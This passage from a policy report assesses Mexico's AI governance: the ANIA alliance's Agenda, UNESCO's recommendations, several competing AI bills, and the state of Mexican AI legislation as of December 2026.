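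The weakness of UNESCO's sequence is the time it takes. UNESCO called for a strategy immediately but put three demanding tasks first: the map, the legal review and the comparison of institutions. There was little chance of finishing them before the new government had to start work on its development plan, because the assessment came out in July 2024, less than three months before that government took office. ANIA skipped a useful step by naming an agency straight away, but this gave the new government something it could act on.

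### A different starting point

In August 2024, a group of Mexican experts proposed basing AI policy on human rights and national sovereignty. They wrote partly for communities and organisations representing people at risk of exclusion, groups that seldom appear in accounts of ANIA's roundtables. They also covered policing and military use, which do not appear in the summaries of the Agenda. If the full text also omits these uses, the gap is serious, because mistakes there can lead to people being wrongly imprisoned or killed, and the state would be regulating itself.

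The two approaches share a commitment to human rights, and ANIA also wanted to strengthen Mexico's "technological sovereignty". But this goal is difficult to combine with ANIA's approach to infrastructure. Robles Belmont and Sued write that the state would mainly attract and coordinate private investment, and that large-scale computing would be a low priority. They think this would make it easier for foreign capital to enter than for Mexico to develop its own scientific and technological capacity.

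Robles Belmont and Sued contrast the Agenda with two OECD papers that give the state a much larger role in providing computing power. The comparison is a little unfair, since one of them is about national computing capacity and ANIA was writing about AI policy as a whole. Still, Lagunes had said she wanted Mexicans to develop AI as well as consume it. Without a plan for access to computing power, many of the new graduates and research centres would depend on whatever foreign cloud companies offered them.

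### Priorities, costs and the most capable systems

ANIA made 102 proposals, counting the 56 actions separately. The summaries do not rank them, which is a problem for a document aimed at a government with six years in office and a limited budget. A law on personal data, new school curricula and a national agency would all take a lot of political effort, and a minister reading the summaries could not tell which ANIA wanted first.

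ANIA asked for more investment in research and infrastructure, but the summaries contain no amounts or cost estimates. UNESCO was no more precise when it asked for "sufficient" public money for cybersecurity. Since UNESCO had found no line for AI in the federal budget, even a rough estimate would have helped. The three recommendations on indicators could have made progress easier to check, but the OECD's page records no evaluation of the Agenda.

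The dangers described in the summaries are mostly biased algorithms, privacy violations, cyberattacks and job losses. The summaries do not mention risks specific to the most capable AI systems, such as help with making biological weapons or a loss of human control. Governments were already discussing these risks, and Brazil and Chile had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, though Mexico had not.

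Mexico has limited power over models that companies train in the United States or China. Even for ordinary damage claims, García Giorganaa and colleagues expect most AI developers to be abroad and enforcement against them to require international cooperation. Mexico could still have asked developers to report serious incidents, or sought a role in international safety testing. A domestic sandbox would do little about dangerous abilities, because a model can acquire them long before anyone applies to test a product in Mexico.

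## What Congress did with the proposals

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on AI, and there was no sign that it had amended Article 73 to give itself clear authority to pass one. Legislators had filed several AI bills since ANIA presented its Agenda, and some contain ideas that ANIA had promoted. The two most detailed bills do not name ANIA or the Agenda, and the best evidence of influence is a citation to a paper that probably came from one of ANIA's partners.

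### The new Senate

Rolando Zapata Bello, who chairs the AI commission that the new Senate set up, belongs to the PRI, an opposition party. President Claudia Sheinbaum's party, Morena, dominates both chambers with its allies, so Zapata can hold hearings and draft a law but needs Morena's votes to pass one. The commission's secretary, Juanita Guerra Mena, belongs to the Green Party, which is allied with Morena and was also Lagunes's party. With Lagunes gone, Guerra was probably ANIA's most useful contact in the Senate.

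Vocero reported that Zapata Bello wanted the commission to spend its second year examining the constitutional route to a general law. He also planned to work on AI training with the science and education ministries and the government's new digital agency. ANIA had lacked this kind of cooperation.

### The April 2025 session

In April 2025, Cristina Martínez Pinto, who heads the consultancy PIT Policy Lab, presented a case study of ANIA to the commission. She had written it with Luz Elena González Zepeda, and CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, had published it. The study was not an independent evaluation, because Microsoft was involved in both the study and ANIA.

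*ANIA Mexico Use Case* (Martínez Pinto and González Zepeda, 2024) mostly highlights ANIA's own output as its achievements: the Agenda, the training programme and the write-ups of AI projects. None of these shows that a law or a ministry's policy changed. It was therefore early to recommend ANIA as a model for other countries, although they could still learn from how it brought the sectors together.

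The study's criticisms are more convincing because its partners had little reason to exaggerate them. Besides the federal government's low participation, the study identified technical barriers to adopting AI and the effects of political transitions, according to Mexico Business News. Lagunes's departure from the Senate had shown that ANIA was especially exposed to these transitions.

The study proposed making ANIA a permanent advisory body so that it would keep its legitimacy and outlast any one senator. At the session, legislators said several Senate commissions would evaluate the study and use it to prepare a comprehensive bill. The next step would be a Mexican AI law based on technical evidence and consultation.

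There is no sign that the Senate gave ANIA permanent status, and none of the later bills known in any detail would do so. ANIA's name was still in use a month after the session, when the programme of a telecommunications conference, M360 Series' *Alejandra Lagunes*, listed her as its representative for a talk on 28 May 2025, though it also called her a senator, which she no longer was. Later mentions of ANIA are hard to find. Press accounts of the main AI discussions in autumn 2026 name senators, deputies, academics, companies and a communication academy, but not ANIA. The alliance may still exist as a network, but it no longer seems to play a visible part in the debate it helped to start.

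### The power to legislate

In December 2023, Lagunes called constitutional change the urgent reform. Article 73 still did not mention AI in February 2025, when Imelda Sanmiguel Sánchez, a senator from the conservative PAN, proposed an amendment. Her *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto* (Sanmiguel Sánchez, 2025) would add "artificial intelligence" to fraction XVII, which already allows Congress to legislate on information and communication technologies, broadcasting, telecommunications, the internet, the post and federal waters.

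She argued mainly that Congress needed certainty about its power to legislate on AI. Legislators in the previous Congress had introduced AI bills on subjects from sexual deepfakes to new government bodies, but they had also debated whether the federation had the power to pass them. An express power would settle that question. Congress could then pass a broad law and leave the details to administrative rules, which agencies can change more quickly as the technology develops.

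The term "information and communication technologies" arguably already covers much of AI, so the amendment would partly be a precaution. Sanmiguel wanted to clarify what belongs to the federation and what to the states, but fraction XVII only lists subjects on which Congress can pass federal laws, so her two added words would not clarify that division by themselves.

On 6 August 2026, Gabriela Jiménez, deputy leader of Morena's group in the lower house, submitted a similar proposal to the Permanent Commission. Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026) reports that it would let Congress pass laws on the "use and implementation" of AI systems. La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026) adds that it would change the same fraction. This time the proposal came from a leader of the party with the most votes.

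Meanwhile, state legislators had introduced about 200 AI bills by August 2026 and passed 39 of them, but only two states had defined AI, El Imparcial's *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México* (2026) reported. A company operating across Mexico could face different rules for the same system, often without knowing whether the system counted as AI. A national law will be harder to write if states have to undo what they have already passed.

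### Guerra's bill

Guerra filed her bill, the *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Guerra Mena, 2025), in December 2025, eight months after the session on ANIA. The bill proposed a national AI agency, a supporting centre, a council with a representative from every state, and a national AI plan that the government would update every six years. Companies would have to train their workers to use AI, and data centres would have to meet environmental standards.

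These aims overlap with the Agenda, but much of the bill is far stricter than anything ANIA is known to have proposed. It would:

- ban the sale of any AI system that a federal body had not evaluated and authorised, even if the risk was low
- prohibit companies from replacing human labour with AI
- stop people from profiting from most images, text, music and software generated with AI, with fines of up to 250,000 of the units Mexico uses to set penalties, or about 28 million pesos at the 2025 rate
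- make AI an "electronic person" with obligations but no rights

It is unclear how the bill's "electronic person" would work. The bill would require an AI system to pay for damage it caused, but the system would have no money or property of its own. Other articles would make companies and users liable, which is more practical, but a company might try to avoid blame by shifting it to the electronic person.

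The ban on replacing workers has a similar problem, because almost any useful software replaces some human labour and the bill does not set a threshold. ANIA proposed retraining workers and guaranteeing their labour rights.

The bill's main model was the EU AI Act, which Guerra cites. Her high-risk areas include biometrics, education, employment, migration, justice and public services, all of which are on the European list. Four of her five types of limited-risk system closely follow the EU law's exceptions for systems that would otherwise be high-risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or improve the result of earlier human work. Because Guerra used these exceptions to define a separate category, it is unclear where an ordinary chatbot would belong.

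Guerra's bill has no regulatory sandbox and no neurorights. It defines AI as a scientific discipline, whereas ANIA had adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system. It also contains a long list of offences, with prison terms of up to 40 years for using AI to threaten public security, an approach Lagunes had complained about in 2023. The bill also seems to bar AI-made scientific and technological projects from national prizes, which could have caused problems for the competition that ANIA helped to run in 2024.

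### Ruiz's bill

Karina Ruiz, a Morena senator, followed with a different bill in February 2026. The *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* would require the executive to publish a national AI strategy within 180 days after the law takes effect. A new regulatory agency under the science ministry, Secihti, would have to start work within the same period. It would classify systems by risk, investigate complaints and issue technical opinions that federal bodies would have to follow.

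The bill recognises five neurorights: autonomy of the will, physical and psychological integrity, non-discrimination, privacy, and fairness without undue neurological manipulation. The first four are mostly existing rights under a new name. The bill does not specify what a company may do with data from a brain-reading headset, so the agency would have to decide.

The bill has other gaps. It would punish anyone who used an unauthorised high-risk system, but it does not define high risk or explain how to get authorisation. It would also punish a lack of certification "required in this law" without specifying which systems need it. The agency could fill these gaps with its own rules, but companies would not know how to comply until it did.

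Ruiz does not name ANIA, but she repeatedly cites the paper *Panorama de la Inteligencia Artificial en México*, whose subtitle refers to a national strategy and the relevance of the sandbox. This is almost certainly the paper the British embassy released after working with ANIA on the Agenda. Ruiz cites it for her bill's central argument, that Mexico needs a legal framework that creates a strategy, sets out providers' duties and updates consumer and personal data laws. Her introduction also calls for an agency that would combine digital development, innovation and emerging technologies, much as the embassy had proposed.

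She did not adopt everything in the paper. Her introduction mentions that other countries have planned sandboxes, but her articles do not create one. Her agency would also answer to a ministry, whereas the embassy wanted the head of its agency to work in the Office of the President.

### The Senate proposal of spring 2026

A broader proposal emerged in the Senate in spring 2026 after ten months of consultations with experts, according to El Cronista. It divides offences into minor, serious and very serious. The most serious include:

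- using AI for cognitive, political or electoral manipulation against democratic principles
- operating autonomous systems that can seriously harm people
- developing tools designed mainly for fraud, extortion or impersonation

Penalties would range from a public reprimand to fines, suspensions and the permanent closure of a platform. The proposal would also prohibit AI practices that seriously harm women or girls, either intentionally or as a foreseeable result of their design. The foreseeability test would cover a developer who ignored an obvious danger without meaning any harm.

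A National AI Authority would issue certifications, impose penalties and report each year on emerging risks. It would include an advisory council with members from the public, private, academic and social sectors, and an observatory to detect bias against women and vulnerable groups. The proposal also includes tax incentives, credit and a national fund for AI development, which makes it closer to ANIA's mix of regulation and promotion than Guerra's bill is.

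The proposal defines neurorights as protections for personal identity, mental privacy, cognitive integrity and freedom of thought, a more detailed definition than the one in Ruiz's bill. El Cronista describes this as a potential precedent for Latin America, but Chile had already set one.

The proposal and Ruiz's bill have a similar range of penalties, and both single out fraud, extortion and impersonation, so they may share some drafting. If so, the neurorights in both would not be independent evidence of ANIA's influence.

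### How much came from ANIA

| Bill or proposal | Does it name ANIA or the Agenda? | What it shares with ANIA's work | Links through people or papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmiguel Sánchez, February 2025 | No | Constitutional reform, which Lagunes had called urgent | None known |
| Guerra Mena, December 2025 | No | National agency, training, rules for data centres | Guerra commented on ANIA's case study in April 2025 and belongs to Lagunes's party |
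| Ruiz Ruiz, February 2026 | No | National strategy, agency, neurorights | Cites what is almost certainly the British embassy's paper |
| Senate proposal, spring 2026 | Not in El Cronista's account | Neurorights, multi-sector council, support for innovation | The Senate AI Commission had received ANIA's case study |

Most of the shared provisions are weak evidence that senators drew on the Agenda, because they have other likely sources. Risk levels are central to the EU AI Act, and UNESCO recommended better data protection, a new institution and a national strategy.

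Neurorights are better evidence because they were less common, but they could also have come from Chile's reform or the neurorights bill the Senate was already reviewing in 2024.

ANIA probably influenced Ruiz's bill indirectly, through the embassy's paper. Guerra had the closest known contact with ANIA, yet her bill differs most from ANIA's approach. ANIA's influence on the spring proposal is harder to judge because the proposal has more in common with ANIA's work, but many other people had a chance to shape it during ten months of consultations.

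There is no evidence that Senator Alejandro Murat had a part in the bills or the commission's work. Guerra, Ruiz and Sanmiguel each signed their own bill, and accounts of the commission's work name Zapata Bello and Guerra.

### Fewer independent regulators

The abolition of INAI and the IFT removed regulators that both ANIA and UNESCO had counted on. INAI's data protection work went to the federal anti-corruption ministry, which now oversees how the rest of the government uses people's data, including in AI systems.

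The IFT could no longer take on responsibility for AI, an option UNESCO had suggested. A new autonomous body also became less likely, because Congress had just decided to abolish several existing ones. The agency in Ruiz's bill would belong to the executive, so it would probably lack the autonomy UNESCO wanted.

The new government also created the Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications. According to the OECD, the agency's main purpose is to put government procedures online, and it is also meant to reduce corruption and unify the state's technological capabilities. The OECD includes this description in its catalogue entry for ANIA, which could lead readers to think that the agency and ANIA are connected.

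The agency resembles ANIA's proposed National Digital Agency a little, but a much more likely model is the digital agency that Sheinbaum had set up years earlier as head of Mexico City's government. ANIA also wanted its agency to coordinate the ethical use of AI, which is a different job from digitising paperwork. The spring proposal would bring the new agency closer to ANIA's idea by making it the government's technical arm for AI.

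Guerra's bill would create an *Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, an official body that would share the initials ANIA with the alliance but have no connection to it.

### Still no national strategy

ANIA's most practical request was that the next government include AI in its National Development Plan. Lagunes made the request publicly in December 2023, according to Vocero's *Proponen en el Senado incluir en PND del próximo gobierno estrategias* (2023). One of the cross-cutting themes in the 2025-2030 plan is public innovation for national technological development. This theme could be a basis for AI policy, but it is much less than the national strategy ANIA wanted, and there is no known evidence that it came from ANIA.

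In a 2025 presentation, Mexico's science ministry, Secihti, repeated UNESCO's finding that the country had no national AI strategy and described policy on digitalisation, cybersecurity and equipment as disjointed.

Specialists were still making the same complaint at a discussion at UNAM on 22 September 2026. Navarrete Lezama (2026) reports in *Avanza ley de IA entre alertas por falta de una estrategia nacional* that Salma Jalife, president of Centro México Digital, wanted Mexico to decide its role in AI. She warned that the country lacked the investment, infrastructure and skills to develop its own technology. Much like UNESCO, she also questioned writing rules before understanding what they would cover.

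Her colleague Alberto Farca wanted a national vision and separate strategies for health, education and industrial policy. He thought domestic AI depended on better access to public information. Pablo Pruneda Gross of UNAM's legal research institute said Mexico had come late to regulation and should learn from Europe, the United States and China without copying them.

Zapata Bello proposed that the general law require the state to issue a strategy. He also wanted to separate risky systems from those that could be left to self-regulation, a distinction close to ANIA's approach. A legal duty would give Congress more leverage than ANIA had, since the executive could ignore the Agenda without breaking the law. But it would not guarantee funding or a good strategy, and the government could meet the deadline with a vague document.

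Deputy Hugo Luna Vázquez preferred a short general law that would serve as a "flight plan", with separate reforms for health, education, finance and intellectual property. This approach would be easier to keep up to date, but it would require many more laws. Congress had not yet passed a general AI law.

### Where the law stood in December 2026

In the summer of 2026, President Sheinbaum announced a debate on AI regulation, and Morena's deputies said they were ready, according to Cuarto Poder's *Morena se prepara para legislar sobre la Inteligencia Artificial*. One of them, Claudia Rivera Vivanco, had already proposed a bill on privacy, transparency and corruption, and she urged her colleagues to start work on it.

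In September, a party group in the lower house promised to support the president's call once a constitutional reform, possibly the change to Article 73, had passed, according to La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). *Urge diputado de Morena en punto de acuerdo regular la IA* (Domínguez, 2026) reported that a month later, Morena deputy Alejandro Carvajal Hidalgo said there was still no AI law and called for a legislative commission to study the subject. He was mainly worried about companies replacing workers.

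The Senate's AI commission was also still working on its general law as of 21 October, according to HoyTamaulipas' *Senado busca regular inteligencia artificial ante riesgos para empleos y privacidad* (2026), so the spring text was probably a draft for discussion. The article covered an event named after Claude, Anthropic's AI model, where the company's representative in Mexico argued that rules from countries such as the United States and Japan would not necessarily suit Mexican needs. Managers from the bank Santander, the online school Platzi and the medical platform Doctoralia also spoke.

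Zapata Bello said the commission was taking such contributions into account. As at ANIA's tables, companies were well represented among the speakers, and the report names no trade union, even though jobs were one of the main subjects.

Quadratín's *Presentó AMDC 58 propuestas al Senado para fortalecer ley sobre IA* (2026) reported on 24 November that the Mexican Academy of Communication had made 58 proposals on an AI bill in the Senate after 12 of its members reviewed it. The academy also took part in discussions of another bill, which deputies Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez were preparing. In *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?*, published in Excélsior that month, López-Portillo (2026) argued for a law that protects rights and encourages innovation without making Mexico dependent on foreign technology.

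Legislators had hoped to pass a general law by the end of 2026, but this now looks very unlikely. The ordinary session ends on 15 December, and the legally secure route first requires a constitutional amendment, which at least 17 of the 32 state legislatures must approve. Congress could pass a narrower federal law sooner under its existing powers, but it would still have to choose among several competing bills that differ on matters as basic as whether a company may use AI to do a worker's job.
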